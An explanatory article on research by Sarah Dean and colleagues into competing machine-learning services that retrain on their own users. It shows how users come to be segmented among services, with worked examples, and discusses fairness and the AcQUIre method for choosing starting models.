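# Sarah Dean and coauthors on services that retrain while users choose among them

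## Services that learn only from the users who choose them

Many online services use predictive models and repeatedly retrain them on data from their own users. A music platform, for instance, predicts which songs a listener will skip and updates those predictions from the skips it records. These users chose the service, many of them probably because it already worked tolerably well for them, so they are not a random sample of the public. Sarah Dean of Cornell University and several coauthors study what happens when multiple such services retrain while users gradually move toward whichever one serves them best. Their main finding is that each group of users tends to end up at a single service.

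Services that learn only from the users who choose them are subject to a feedback loop. Suppose a social media platform recommends content that younger people find dull, so they spend less time there. The platform then has less data about them. It also has less reason to improve for them, because it trains to please its average user and fewer of its users are now young. The recommendations stay dull or get duller, and more young people leave. A rival that does slightly better with young people benefits from the same loop. Researchers call this an endogenous distribution shift, a change in the data that the learning system helps cause. Dean (2023) used the term in this sense in a talk at New York University, *Participation Dynamics in Learning Systems*.

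### Two earlier results

Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, modeled the loop for a single service. In their setup, the number of users a group has next round is the number who stay plus a fixed number of newcomers. The fraction who stay falls as the group's average loss, a measure of prediction error, rises. Each round, the service fits a new model that minimizes average loss over all current users.

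In the first simulation by Hashimoto and colleagues, two equally large groups each gain 1,000 newcomers a round, and one classifier starts out about equally accurate for both. Then chance leaves one group slightly smaller, the next model fits it slightly worse, and after 500 rounds the training sample contains almost nobody from that group. The group never dies out, because newcomers keep arriving. Once the classifier is no more accurate than a coin flip for its members, half of them leave each round and the group settles at around 2,000 users. Its share of users collapses because the well-served group grows far larger. They call this combination of low average loss and high loss for a small group "representation disparity".

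A simple example shows how fragile the fair state is. Half the users have the value −1 and half have +1, the service must announce one number for all of them, and each user's loss is the squared distance between their value and that number. Announcing 0 gives both halves the same loss. To test whether this state is stable, Hashimoto and colleagues compare how far a small change in the user mix moves the groups' losses with how strongly the population resists such a change. If users stay with probability exp(−loss), the first quantity is 4 and the second is about 3.4. Because the first is larger, any small change in the mix eventually moves the announced number toward one half's value. If the loss is the absolute distance instead, even the smallest majority moves the best number all the way to its own value, and no retention function can prevent this.

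They propose distributionally robust optimization, which trains against the worst reweighting of the data within a set distance. In effect, it puts extra weight on high-loss examples, and it doesn't need to know who belongs to which group. They tested it on an autocomplete system by having Amazon Mechanical Turk workers retype tweets in either African-American or Standard American English. For the African-American English tweets, median satisfaction rose from 3.7 to 4.0 out of 5, and the share of workers willing to keep using the system rose from 0.7 to 0.85. These results are encouraging but weak evidence about real attrition, because the researchers assigned the tweets and simulated the later rounds from survey answers.

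A user who quits in this model has no other service to join. In *Competing AI* (2021), Ginart, Zhang and colleagues let users choose among competing predictors, with the review sites Yelp and Tripadvisor as their running example. Each predictor begins with a small random sample. Users arrive one at a time, and each is more likely to pick a predictor that gets their case right. Only the chosen predictor receives that user's data. Chance differences between the starting samples then grow. When four neural networks competed to recognize five hand postures, and users were good at picking, each network became strong on one or two postures and poor on the rest. With eight competitors on a dataset about adults' incomes, one specialized in men and another in women, though nobody had designed them to. The competing predictors were less accurate on the general population than the same predictors trained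 on equally many random samples.

Users may still gain, since they need only one predictor that suits them. How much they gain depends on the number of competitors. In one of the posture experiments, the accuracy that users experienced peaked at 16 predictors and then declined. The total amount of data was fixed, so each predictor had less of it when there were more competitors. Ginart and colleagues proved that for two-class problems, under certain conditions, the best number of predictors is finite and greater than one when users are moderately well informed. In their illustrative figures, this means users are between about two and seven times as likely to pick a correct predictor as an incorrect one.

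### One paper, three titles

Dean wrote the central paper with Mihaela Curmei of the University of California, Berkeley, and with Lillian Ratliff, Jamie Morgenstern and Maryam Fazel of the University of Washington. It is easy to mistake for three papers because its title changed twice. It first circulated as *Multi-learner risk reduction under endogenous participation dynamics* (Dean, Curmei and colleagues, 2022). By the update of May 2023 it was called *Emergent segmentation from participation dynamics and multi-learner retraining*. The published version, from the AISTATS conference in Valencia, is *Emergent specialization from participation dynamics and multi-learner retraining* (Dean, Curmei and colleagues, 2024).

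The 2024 version has the same core definitions and main theorems as the 2023 version, but a wider range of intended applications. A "group" can now also be a type of task, and the introduction adds an example with two large language models, one good at creative work and the other at homework questions, each attracting more of the prompts it already handles well. This may be why "specialization" replaced "segmentation" in the title, since the older word suggests people more than tasks. According to the summary of the 2022 version on Curmei's page, having several services "often" produces better overall loss and less representation disparity. In the later abstracts, several services "lead to better outcomes", with no "often" and no mention of less disparity.

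Dean and colleagues cite usage statistics as signs of such sorting in real markets. Facebook and LinkedIn have older users, while Snapchat, TikTok, Tumblr and Twitch have younger ones. Pinterest's users are mostly women, and Twitch's lean male. Most music streaming users are with Tencent in China, Spotify in Mexico, and Anghami in the Middle East and North Africa, although no single service dominates in the United States, Russia or India. In consumer genetic testing, their third example, accuracy varies with ancestry, and people of African descent are less likely to use a large service such as 23andMe and more likely to use a specialist such as AfricanAncestry.

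They do not claim that retraining is necessarily the main factor, and they name network effects and open competition between firms as others. This caution is warranted, because the statistics show who uses each service but not how well it predicts for each group over time. Only figures of that kind could separate the effect of the loop from that of, say, language or a head start in one country, so the examples make the model plausible but do not test it.

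### The model

The population consists of $n$ groups. Group $i$ makes up a fraction $\beta_i$ of the population, and its members' data follow a fixed distribution. A group can be as broad as a demographic or as narrow as one person. There are $m$ services. The participation of group $i$ in service $j$, written $\alpha_{ij}$, is the share of the group's members, or of their time, that goes to that service. Each group's shares add up to one, and a "null" service whose model never changes can represent opting out. Service $j$ has a model with parameters $\theta_j$, and the model's risk for group $i$, written $R_i(\theta_j)$, is the average loss it causes that group.

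Dean and colleagues build the theory around one standard rule for each side. Users follow multiplicative weights:

$$\alpha_{ij}^{t+1} = \frac{\alpha_{ij}^{t}\,\exp(-\gamma R_i(\theta_j^t))}{\sum_{k=1}^{m}\alpha_{ik}^{t}\,\exp(-\gamma R_i(\theta_k^t))}$$

The update multiplies the group's share at each service by a factor that gets smaller as the risk there gets larger, then rescales the shares so that they add up to one. The constant $\gamma > 0$ sets how sharply users react to risk. Suppose young people split their time evenly between an old platform, where their risk is 2, and a new one, where it is 1. With $\gamma = 1$, the old platform's share falls from 50% to 27% in one round and, if neither model changes, to 12% in the next.

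Services, for their part, take a gradient step, a small change of parameters in the direction that most quickly lowers the average loss of their current users:

$$\theta_j^{t+1} = \theta_j^{t} - \eta_t \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_{ij}\,\nabla R_i(\theta_j^t), \qquad w_{ij} = \frac{\alpha_{ij}\beta_i}{\sum_{k=1}^{n}\alpha_{kj}\beta_k}$$

Here $\eta_t$ is the step size, and $w_{ij}$ is the fraction of service $j$'s usage that comes from group $i$. This weight creates the feedback loop, because as members of a group leave a service, the group counts for less in the average that the service minimizes. If young people are a fifth of the population and everyone else stays on the old platform, their weight in its training is 11% at the start, 6% after one round and 3% after two.

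The theorems cover a wider class of behaviour than these two rules. An update is *risk-reducing* if it does not raise the updater's own average loss when the other side is held fixed. A group's loss is averaged over the services it uses, and a service's loss is averaged over its current users. An update is *risk-minimizing in the limit* if, with the other side again held fixed, it strictly lowers any loss that is above its minimum, and repeating it brings the loss down to that minimum. Multiplicative weights meet this stronger condition provided that the group starts with some participation, however small, at every service, because a share of zero stays zero under multiplication. Gradient descent meets it if the risks are smooth and the steps are small and shrink at a suitable pace. A group that moves only when a rival is better by some fixed margin is risk-reducing but not risk-minimizing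 in the limit, since it can stay forever with a slightly worse service.

These definitions apply only with the other side held fixed. In the actual process both sides move, so a group can make a sensible switch and still see its loss go up after the next retraining. Individual groups and services have such setbacks in the simulations that Dean and colleagues ran.

The class also leaves out a natural kind of user, who has no memory and divides time according to present quality. Dean and colleagues list a rule like this as risk-reducing, but it does not satisfy their definition in general. Under the rule, a group leaves 20% of its participation at one service permanently and spreads the other 80% in inverse proportion to risk. Suppose that past risks had put 99% of the movable 80% at service A and 1% at service B, and that the risks are now 1 and 1.1. The rule resets the split to about 52 and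 48, which raises the average risk of that part from 1.00 to 1.05. A memoryless user facing two fixed models keeps the same split for good, whereas under multiplicative weights a small advantage compounds each round.

Dean and colleagues assume that each group's risk is a convex and differentiable function of the parameters. Convex means bowl-shaped, so a service that keeps moving downhill cannot get stuck in a poor local dip. Linear and logistic regression meet this condition, but neural networks generally do not, so the language models in the 2024 paper's introduction are an analogy that the theorems do not cover. The researchers also assume that there are no more services than groups, which is a mild condition when a group can be a single person.

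In the basic model, a service does not know which group a user belongs to, beyond what the data happen to reveal, so it cannot deliberately try to attract a neglected group. It also learns nothing from people who never choose it. Narang, Dean and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics of Learning under User Choice*, later showed that services in this position can converge to models that perform arbitrarily badly on the population as a whole. However, the basic model has each service train on the exact average loss of its users, as if it had unlimited data, however small its market share. Unlike in the social media example, the service therefore never runs short of data about a shrinking group, although that group still loses weight in training. The model also does not produce the decline that Ginart and colleagues found with too many competitors, because that decline came from each service having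 too little data.

Finally, neither users nor services plan ahead. Users go where the predictions are better now, without considering how their choice will affect the next model. Services fit the users they have, and do not accept a worse fit now to win a rival's users later. Dean and colleagues leave strategic services to future work. In *Strategic Usage in a Multi-Learner Setting*, Shekhtman and Dean (2024) studied strategic users, who choose among services to get a favourable classification, and found that naive retraining can then oscillate instead of settling.

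## Why each group of users ends up with a single service

The loss of a single group or service can go up when the other side moves. Total risk, the loss that users experience at the services they use, averaged over the whole population, never goes up. Dean and colleagues define it as

$$R^{\text{total}}(\alpha,\Theta)=\sum_{i,j}\alpha_{ij}\,\beta_i\,R_i(\theta_j)$$

where the sum runs over every group $i$ and every service $j$, and $\Theta$ stands for all the services' models together. Nobody in the market tries to minimize this number, but it determines where the market can come to rest.

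### Why total risk never rises

There are two ways to add up the double sum. Taken group by group, it is the average of the groups' losses, weighted by group size. Taken service by service, it is the average of the services' losses, weighted by each service's share of all usage:

$$R^{\text{total}}=\sum_{i}\beta_i\Big[\sum_j\alpha_{ij}R_i(\theta_j)\Big]=\sum_{j}u_j\,\bar R_j,\qquad u_j=\sum_i\beta_i\alpha_{ij}$$

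Here $\bar R_j$ is service $j$'s average loss on its current users. When users make a risk-reducing move, the models stay fixed and no group's average loss rises. Group sizes don't change, so total risk cannot rise. When services retrain, users stay where they are, so the usage shares $u_j$ don't change. No service's average loss rises, so total risk again cannot rise.

This argument requires users and services to take turns. Suppose one group wants the number 0 but uses a service that announces 1, while a second group wants 1 but uses a service that announces 0. If both sides react fully and simultaneously, the groups swap services while the services swap numbers, so everyone is as badly off as before, and this can repeat forever. Dean and colleagues therefore have users move first and services second in each round, although not every user or service has to move.

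In an example with three groups and two services, each service announces one number, and a group's risk is the squared distance between that number and the group's optimum, the number that suits it best. The optima are 0, 1 and 5, and the groups make up 45%, 45% and 10% of the population. If every group splits its time evenly between the services, both services have the same mix of users and announce its average, 0.95. Total risk is 2.05. The services are identical, so no group has a reason to move, and neither service can lower the risk for the users it has.

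Service A could instead start at 0.9 and service B at 1.0, still with even shares. In each round, users follow multiplicative weights with $\gamma = 1$, and then each service retrains fully, which here means moving to the average optimum of its current users. In the first round, the group at 0 shifts to 55% use of A, and the group at 5 shifts to 69% use of B. Retraining then moves A to about 0.75 and B to about 1.15, and the wider gap gives users more reason to move in the next round.

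| Round | Service A | Service B | Share of the group at 1 that uses A | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 50% | 2.050 |
| 1 | 0.75 | 1.15 | 50% | 2.009 |
| 2 | 0.42 | 1.58 | 49% | 1.711 |
| 3 | 0.34 | 2.11 | 49% | 1.338 |
| 4 | 0.40 | 2.63 | 68% | 1.131 |
| 5 | 0.49 | 4.32 | 95% | 0.494 |
| 6 | 0.50 | 5.00 | 100% | 0.225 |

The group at 1 very slightly favors B for two rounds, then leaves it as B moves toward the group at 5. During this process, the average loss for the group at 1 rises from 0.005 to about 1.1, even though total risk falls in every round.

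### Why the resting states are segmented

An equilibrium is a state that neither the users nor the services leave. The even split at 0.95 is one, but a tiny disturbance sends the market away from it for good. Dean and colleagues show that if both sides are risk-minimizing in the limit, an equilibrium is asymptotically stable when it is an isolated local minimum of total risk, meaning that every other state nearby has a higher total. Since total risk can only fall, a market that starts close enough to such a minimum stays near it. If an equilibrium is not a local minimum, there are states arbitrarily close to it with lower total risk, and a market that moves to one of them cannot return.

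Total risk falls as long as at least one side can still improve on its own. Dean and coauthors write that it strictly falls unless the market is at a local minimum, which is slightly too strong. At the even split, total risk stays constant even though the split is not a local minimum.

What remains is to find the minima. Fix the users' allocation $\alpha$, let every service fit its users as well as it can, and call the resulting total risk $F(\alpha)$:

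$$F(\alpha)=\min_{\Theta}R^{\text{total}}(\alpha,\Theta)$$

For any fixed set of models, total risk is a weighted sum of the shares $\alpha_{ij}$, so it is linear in them. $F$ is the minimum of these linear functions at each point, which makes it concave, or dome-shaped. No point on a straight line can therefore have a lower value of $F$ than the points on both sides of it.

A group that uses two services can shift a little of its time toward either one. These two shifts go in opposite directions along a straight line, so at least one of them lowers $F$ or leaves it the same, and the allocation is not an isolated minimum. Such a pair of shifts is impossible only when every share is 0 or 1, meaning that every group uses exactly one service. These segmented states are the corners of the set of possible allocations.

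In the example, if ten percentage points of the group at 5 move from A to B, starting from the even split, total risk falls from 2.048 to 2.041 once both services have refitted. Moving the ten points from B to A instead lowers it by the same amount. Either shift gives the services different audiences, and two services fitted to different audiences can achieve a lower total risk than two identical services.

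The theorem describes the states in which the market can settle, but not how long it takes to reach them. Dean and colleagues leave that question to future work because answering it would require stronger assumptions about how users and services behave.

### Which partitions last

Not every segmented state is stable. Suppose group $i$ uses service $j$ and moves a small share $\varepsilon$ of its time to service $k$. To a first approximation, total risk changes by

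$$\varepsilon\,\beta_i\,\big[R_i(\theta_k)-R_i(\theta_j)\big]$$

The services' own adjustments don't appear here because each model already minimizes its average loss, so a slight change to it has almost no effect on that loss. If the bracket is positive for every group and every alternative service, each small move raises total risk and the state is asymptotically stable. If some group would strictly prefer another service, the state is not stable. To test a partition, one fits each service to its own users and checks whether any group would prefer another service. The theorem also requires the best models to be unique, which rules out a service with no users because nothing would determine its model.

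The example has three partitions that give each service at least one group. If the groups at 0 and 1 share a service, it announces 0.5 and the other announces 5. Every group strictly prefers its own service, so the partition is stable, with a total risk of 0.225. If the groups at 1 and 5 share, their service announces about 1.73. This doesn't serve the group at 1 well, but the other service, at 0, is even farther from it. This partition is therefore stable too, with a total risk of 1.309. If the groups at 0 and 5 share, their service announces about 0.91 and the other announces 1. The group at 5 would switch because 1 is slightly closer to it, so the partition is unstable, with a total risk of 2.045, almost the same as with no sorting.

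The second partition lasts only if the group at 5 is less than a third as large as the group at 1, because the group at 1 stays only while the shared service announces less than 2. If the three groups were equally large, the shared service would announce 3 and the group at 1 would leave.

Dean and colleagues also give a geometric condition for cases in which a group always prefers the model closer to its optimum. In an asymptotically stable segmented state, the smallest convex shape around the optima of one service's groups does not overlap the corresponding shape for any other service. This is because the points closer to one model than to another lie on one side of a straight boundary halfway between the two, so each service's groups have to lie on its own side. On a line, each service gets an unbroken stretch, which excludes the partition that puts 0 and 5 together, since 1 lies between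 them. The condition is necessary but not sufficient. With three equal groups, the partition that puts 1 and 5 together satisfies it and is still unstable.

### Exceptions to "always segmented"

According to the paper's abstract, asymptotically stable equilibria are "always segmented", but the theorems are more qualified. They cover strongly convex risks, which curve upward everywhere and so have a single lowest point. For these risks, Dean and colleagues prove that a group can use two services in a stable equilibrium only if both services give the group the same risk and both have the best possible model for it. They call such a state *balanced*. The even split at 0.95 meets the first condition but not the second, since 0.95 is not the optimum of any group. Because each group has only one optimum, services that share a group in a balanced state must have identical models.

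Whether a balanced state is stable depends on what users do when services are tied. In the paper's examples, two groups both have risk $\theta^2$ and two services are both at $\theta = 0$. If tied users keep their current shares, every split is an equilibrium. A small disturbance moves the market to a nearby split, so these equilibria are stable but not asymptotically stable. If tied users move half of their time at each service to the other one, both groups reach a 50–50 split in one step and return to it after a disturbance. That equilibrium is asymptotically stable and not segmented, so the "always" in the abstract is wrong as stated. If tied users choose at random, the market may have no equilibrium.

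These exceptions are fragile, because an arbitrarily small change in the groups' risks can destabilize every balanced state. They hardly matter for groups with clearly different needs, but they matter more for users with nearly the same needs, because the differences in loss that drive the sorting are tiny. Two similar services could share such users for a long time before the sorting became noticeable.

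### A simulation with three equal groups

Dean and colleagues simulated a market with three equally large groups and two services. Each group's risk was the squared distance from its own optimum, plus 1. Users shifted between services by multiplicative weights, and services retrained fully. The researchers started the market at the even split, where both services announced the average of the three optima. The market stayed there when undisturbed. Three different small disturbances led to three different segmented states, one for each way of putting two groups on one service and the third on the other. Total risk never rose in any run.

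All three pairings can be stable only if the optima do not lie on one line, because on a line the two outer groups could not share a service. In this market, the theory predicts that the groups will separate but not which of them will end up together, because that depends on small differences at the start.

Dean and her coauthors repeated the runs with two kinds of noise. One version added random disturbances to the services' updates, and the other had services and users estimate losses from finite samples. The paths differed from the noiseless ones, but the market still moved toward the segmented states and stayed near them. This is some evidence that the result does not depend on services knowing their exact average loss, though the test is small and the theorems do not cover noise.

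### Users who want a favourable decision

The argument about total risk assumes that users and services both want accurate predictions. Shekhtman and Dean study users who want a positive decision whether or not they deserve one, such as a loan applicant who will not repay. When such an applicant finds a lender that approves the loan, the applicant gains and the lender's loss rises. Users who switch services can therefore raise the total risk, so the market is not guaranteed to settle.

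Their simplest example has five users and two services. Two users at (1, 1) should be accepted, and three users at (−1, 1), (1, −1) and (−1, −1) should be rejected. The first service starts by accepting everyone whose first coordinate is positive, and the second everyone whose second coordinate is positive. The user at (1, −1) therefore goes to the first service, which retrains on its current users and learns to separate them by the second coordinate. The user at (−1, 1) goes to the second service, which learns to separate its users by the first coordinate. The services have now swapped rules, so these two users swap services. The cycle repeats forever because each service retrains without the user it last learned to reject.

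The remedy is to retrain on past data as well. In Shekhtman and Dean's model, older observations count for less and less but never drop out. They prove that with any nonzero amount of memory, the market reaches a state in finite time in which every service classifies all its users correctly and every undeserving user has given up. They assume that some classifier in the available class is right about every user, so retraining with memory always selects a model that makes no error on anyone the service has seen. Only a user new to the service can then cause an error, and there are finitely many pairs of a user and a service, so errors eventually stop. They also assume that a service keeps its model when retraining offers no improvement. Otherwise it could switch to an equally good model that wrongly accepts someone it has never seen.

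In an experiment on data about genuine and forged banknotes, five memoryless services changed irregularly for ten rounds, and then two of them kept trading users. With memory, the market settled after four rounds. It settled after seven on synthetic data about fraudulent bank account applications. For that test, the researchers removed the points that a linear classifier got wrong so that a perfect classifier would exist. The test therefore checks the theorem but doesn't provide evidence about real fraud, where there may be no perfect rule and a slight memory of old cases might not be enough.

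Memory makes the services' decisions accurate, but users may not be segmented as they are in the basic model. In the final state, deserving users may split their time among several services that accept them, or keep moving between them.

### When improving the present makes the future worse

In the basic model, a group's risk at a service depends only on the service's model, not on how many other people use the service. Kiyohara, Yao and Dean (2025), in *Policy Design for Two-sided Platforms with Participation Dynamics*, drop this assumption. They model a single platform, such as a video site, that recommends groups of providers to groups of viewers. A provider group grows when it gets more exposure, a viewer group grows when it is more satisfied, and larger provider groups offer better content. A *greedy* policy shows each viewer group the providers that currently suit it best.

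Suppose sports videos are mediocre now but would become excellent if more people made them, while cooking videos are decent and will stay that way. The greedy policy shows cooking videos, so the sports videos never get the exposure they need to improve. Kiyohara and colleagues split any policy's shortfall into two parts. *Policy regret* is the loss from not showing today's viewers the best of today's content. *Population regret* is the loss from having different numbers of viewers and providers than the best policy would have produced. The greedy policy has no policy regret, but it takes no account of population regret.

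How much this matters depends on the platform. In a synthetic test with 20 groups on each side, the greedy policy did worse in the long run than recommending providers at random. In a simulation based on KuaiRec, a dataset with 1,411 viewers and 3,326 videos, it beat random recommendation. Both tests also included a "look-ahead" policy that aims for good populations later. It clearly beat the greedy policy in the synthetic test and roughly matched it on the KuaiRec data, where a mixture of the two did best.

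They also prove that adding random recommendations to the greedy policy does not help if growth improves content linearly and equally for all provider groups. With several viewer groups, however, they prove this only through upper and lower bounds, which are tight when the effects of growth are small. They also compare only mixtures of greedy and random recommendation, so the result is narrower than their description of the greedy policy as "optimal" suggests.

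Banihashem, Collina and colleagues (2026), in *Failure Modes in AI Retraining Dynamics*, find that retraining can fail even when an AI system and its users have the same objective. In their model, users adapt strategically, prompts only partly reveal what users intend, and the system retrains greedily, without trying alternatives to learn from them. In every instance of the model, there is a positive probability that the system settles on a suboptimal outcome because it has explored too little, and in some instances it ends up strictly worse than it began. The first failure is similar to what can happen in the market with optima at 0, 1 and 5, which can get stuck in the stable partition with a total risk of 1.309 when 0.225 is possible. The second cannot happen in the model of Dean and colleagues, where total risk never ends up higher than it started, but their services measure exactly how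 well they serve their current users and don't have to infer what those users want from prompts.

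## What the sorting does to average loss and to small groups

Dean and colleagues define social welfare as any quantity that strictly rises as total risk falls, so the market with optima at 0, 1 and 5 has higher welfare at a total risk of 0.225 than at 1.309. This utilitarian measure counts every person equally, so a loss of 16 for a tenth of the population weighs as much as a loss of 1.6 for everybody. It leaves out how a service would perform for people who never use it, which Narang and colleagues include in the full-population risk they study.

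### Why the best outcome is hard to find

Minimizing total risk is a version of *k*-means clustering, which places *k* centers among a set of points to minimize the sum of squared distances from each point to its nearest center. In the market, each group is a point at its optimum, weighted by its size, and each service is a center. The usual method, Lloyd's algorithm, alternates between assigning every point to its nearest center and moving every center to the average of its points. A market does the same thing if users immediately switch to the best service and services retrain fully.

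Like Lloyd's algorithm, the market can stop at a poor arrangement. The best arrangement, the one with the lowest total risk, is stable under mild assumptions because total risk never rises. But Dean and colleagues point out that finding it is NP-hard in general, even with two services, which means that no known method solves every case in a reasonable time. If the number of services $m$ and the number of model parameters $d$ are fixed, an algorithm can find it in on the order of $n^{md}$ steps for $n$ groups. With 50 groups, three services and ten parameters, that is about $10^{51}$ steps. Users and services that look only at their own losses would probably not find the best arrangement reliably.

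### Who gains from a second service

The three-group example shows how differently the groups can fare. The table gives each group's loss with one service and in the two stable partitions with two services.

| Group | Share of population | One service | 0 and 1 share | 1 and 5 share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimum at 0 | 45% | 0.90 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Optimum at 1 | 45% | 0.0025 | 0.25 | 0.53 |
| Optimum at 5 | 10% | 16.4 | 0 | 10.7 |
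| Total risk | | 2.05 | 0.225 | 1.309 |

A second service helps the small group in both partitions, although in the one with the higher total risk this group is still by far the worst served. The group at 0 also gains in both, but it gains more in that partition, where it has a service to itself, so the groups would not agree on which partition to aim for. The group at 1 loses in both. With a single service, the model is at 0.95, which is almost ideal for this group, but only because the other two groups pull the model in opposite directions. Once one of them leaves, the model moves away from 1.

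### How much worse a stable outcome can be

Dean and colleagues give an example to show that a stable outcome can be arbitrarily worse than the best one, but the parameters they print do not fit the totals they state. A consistent version has groups of sizes $\beta$, $\beta$ and $1-2\beta$, with $\beta$ between 1/3 and 1/2, and optima at 0, 1 and $(1-\beta)/(1-2\beta)$. If the first two groups share a service, it announces 1/2 and total risk is $\beta/2$. If the second and third share a service, it announces their weighted average:

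$$\theta=\frac{\beta\cdot 1+(1-2\beta)\cdot\frac{1-\beta}{1-2\beta}}{1-\beta}=\frac{1}{1-\beta}$$

This number is below 2, so the group at 1 stays and the partition is stable. When two groups share a service, their contribution to total risk is the product of their sizes, divided by the sum of their sizes, times the squared distance between their optima. Here that distance is $\beta/(1-2\beta)$, so total risk is

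$$\frac{\beta(1-2\beta)}{1-\beta}\left(\frac{\beta}{1-2\beta}\right)^2=\frac{\beta^3}{(1-\beta)(1-2\beta)}$$

As $\beta$ approaches 1/2, the third group becomes smaller and more distant. The total risk approaches 1/4 in the better partition and grows without limit in the worse one. At $\beta = 0.49$, the totals are 0.245 and 11.5. The third group is then 2% of the population, and its loss is zero in the better partition and about 554 in the worse one.

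Real users' needs are only finitely far apart. This limits the difference between the two totals but not their ratio, because multiplying all the optima by the same number leaves the ratio unchanged. The ratio is 47 at $\beta = 0.49$ and almost 500 at $\beta = 0.499$.

### Adding more services

The lowest achievable total risk cannot rise when another service joins, since the new service could have no users. Dean and colleagues prove a stronger result for a market at equilibrium where one service splits into two identical copies, each with half of the original's users. If at least one of the original's groups did not already have its best possible model, the new state is unstable, and a small disturbance sends the market to a strictly lower total risk. This happens when the single service at 0.95 splits in two.

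The result compares a single market at different times, so it does not imply that every market with three services is better than every market with two. Suppose groups at 0, 1, 2 and 5 make up 30%, 30%, 30% and 10% of the population. Two services can reach a total risk of 0.6, with the first three groups on one service and the last on the other. Three services can get stuck at 0.675, with the groups at 2 and 5 sharing a service that announces 2.75. The group at 2 stays because the nearest alternative, at 1, is slightly farther away. The small group has a loss of about 5 in this market but none in the one with two services.

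Dean and colleagues also simulated a market with 50 groups, starting with two services. They let the market settle, split one service in two, slightly altered both copies, and repeated this until there were as many services as groups. Total risk fell as services joined, but some groups did worse along the way, as the group at 1 does in the smaller example. In the 2022 version, the researchers reported that the worst-off group's risk also fell. It had to fall by the end, because each group could then have its own model. Real services have limited data, and Ginart and colleagues found that too many competitors can then make users worse off.

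A further simulation uses US census data. Six racial groups, each making up between 1.2% and 61% of the population, choose among three services that predict commute times. Because there are more groups than services, some groups have to share. If the smallest group shared a service with only the largest, it would make up about 2% of the training weight, so the model would fit it well only if its commutes followed a similar pattern to the majority's. The simulation can illustrate how groups with realistic differences would sort if they chose services by accuracy. Because the switching is simulated, it is not evidence that people choose this way.

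### Whether separate services are fair

Dean and colleagues say that multiple services can reduce the loss of small groups that a single service would neglect, but that they also segregate users, which can itself be harmful. They conclude that whether the tradeoff is worthwhile depends on the application. This seems right, since a listener whose music app suits their taste loses little if other people use a different app, whereas separate services for job listings could keep some groups from ever seeing certain openings.

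Two tests from research on fair clustering produce opposite results on the example. The first, proportional representation, requires each cluster to have about the same mix of groups as the population. Two identical services at 0.95 with evenly split users fully meet this requirement, yet the small group's loss is 16.4. Every segmented market fails the test, including the one where no group's loss exceeds 0.25. *Socially Fair Center-based and Linear Subspace Clustering* (2022) cautions that proportional representation can be inadequate when a group's clustering cost better indicates how it is treated. That objection is decisive for a service that affects users only through the quality of its predictions.

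The second test is the average loss of the worst-served group, which Ghadiri, Samadi and Vempala (2020) try to minimize in *Socially Fair k-Means Clustering*. Both stable partitions have a lower worst-group loss than a single service, and the one with a total risk of 0.225 has the lowest that two services can achieve. But a low total risk does not guarantee a low worst-group loss. Ghadiri and colleagues found that the standard Lloyd's algorithm leaves a significant gap between the average losses of different subgroups in census and credit data.

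The three-group example shows why. Suppose the group at 5 shrinks while the other two stay equal in size. Once it is less than 1/63 of the population, or about 1.6%, total risk is lowest when it shares a service with the group at 1, because so few people bear the higher loss. The small group's loss is then above 15, yet this scores better on the welfare measure than joining the other two groups, which would keep everyone's loss at or below 0.25. Dean and colleagues acknowledge that a small group's loss can be arbitrarily high even when total risk is as low as possible. But they also write that the best partition of three groups between two services joins the two groups with the closest optima, which is false when group sizes differ this much.

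Checking each service separately for fairness can miss unfairness across the market. If each service has only one group of users, no service treats its own groups unequally, even if groups on different services are treated very differently. Competing services that are each fair can also be unfair together. *Fairness under Competition* (2025) gives an example with two lenders and two groups of borrowers. Each lender satisfies equal opportunity, meaning it is equally likely to approve creditworthy applicants from either group, but the two lenders together do not.

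### Choosing better starting points

Since the outcome depends on how the services start, a provider that designs several of them could try to choose good starting models. *Initializing Services in Interactive ML Systems for Diverse Users* (Bose, Curmei and colleagues, 2023) proposes an algorithm for this, AcQUIre. All five people who wrote the central paper also worked on this one. The algorithm is designed for a provider that does not know users' preferences in advance and can learn how well a model suits someone only by offering it as a service and observing the loss of those who choose it.

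AcQUIre adds services one at a time:

1. The provider picks a user at random, learns that user's preferences in detail, and builds the first service to fit them exactly.
2. Every user chooses the best service available, and the provider observes each user's loss there.
3. The provider picks another user, with a probability proportional to that loss, so that poorly served people are more likely to be picked.
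4. The provider learns this user's preferences, perhaps in exchange for a discount or a free subscription, and builds a new service around them. Steps 2 to 4 repeat until there are $k$ services.

Suppose 100 people are distributed as in the three-group example and the provider wants two services. If the first person picked has an optimum of 0, the combined loss is 45 for the 45 people at 1 and 250 for the ten people at 5, so the second pick has an 85% chance of being someone at 5. Across all possible first picks, AcQUIre has an 83% chance of placing one service at 5 and the other at 0 or 1, and retraining then leads to the better partition. Picking two people purely at random would give such a start only 18% of the time.

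The method generalizes k-means++, an established way of choosing starting points for Lloyd's algorithm. Bose and colleagues prove that the expected total loss right after initialization is at most

$$K(2+\log k)$$

times the lowest total that $k$ services could achieve if the provider knew everyone's preferences. The factor $K$ depends on how similar the loss functions are among users who would share a service in the best arrangement. The proof requires each user to have a single best model with zero loss. It also requires an approximate triangle inequality, which roughly means that a model that suits one user cannot be terrible for another user with similar preferences. Later switching and retraining do not raise the total, so the bound still holds when the services settle. The ratio of almost 500 between two stable outcomes is thus possible only as an unlucky draw and not as the expected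 result.

The guarantee is loose, however. For squared distance, the formula gives $K = 16$, twice the corresponding constant in the original k-means++ result. With two services, the bound is about 43 times the optimum. In the three-group example, that is a total risk of 9.7, far more than the 2.05 from a single service. The expected total right after initialization is about 0.64, just under three times the optimum.

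A fair version of AcQUIre is designed to keep the worst-served group's loss low. It divides each user's chance of selection by the size of their demographic group, so the provider has to know who belongs to which group. In the three-group example, this raises the chance of a good start from 83% to 97%. The guarantee has the same form, with a slightly different $K$ and an extra factor equal to the number of demographic groups, because the algorithm controls the sum of the groups' average losses, which can be that many times the largest of them. Ordinary AcQUIre has a weaker guarantee for the worst-served group. When all pairs of users are equally similar, its bound is larger by the ratio of the largest group's size to the smallest's, which is about ten for the racial groups in the team's census data.

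Better guarantees exist when the data are known in advance. *Approximation Algorithms for Socially Fair Clustering* (2021) replaces the number of groups $g$ with a factor that grows only like $\log g/\log\log g$. *Constant-Factor Approximation Algorithms for Socially Fair k-Clustering* (2022) removes the dependence on $g$ by allowing up to one extra center per group. The improvement may be small for two sexes or a handful of racial groups. Neither method is designed for a provider that must launch services before it has data.

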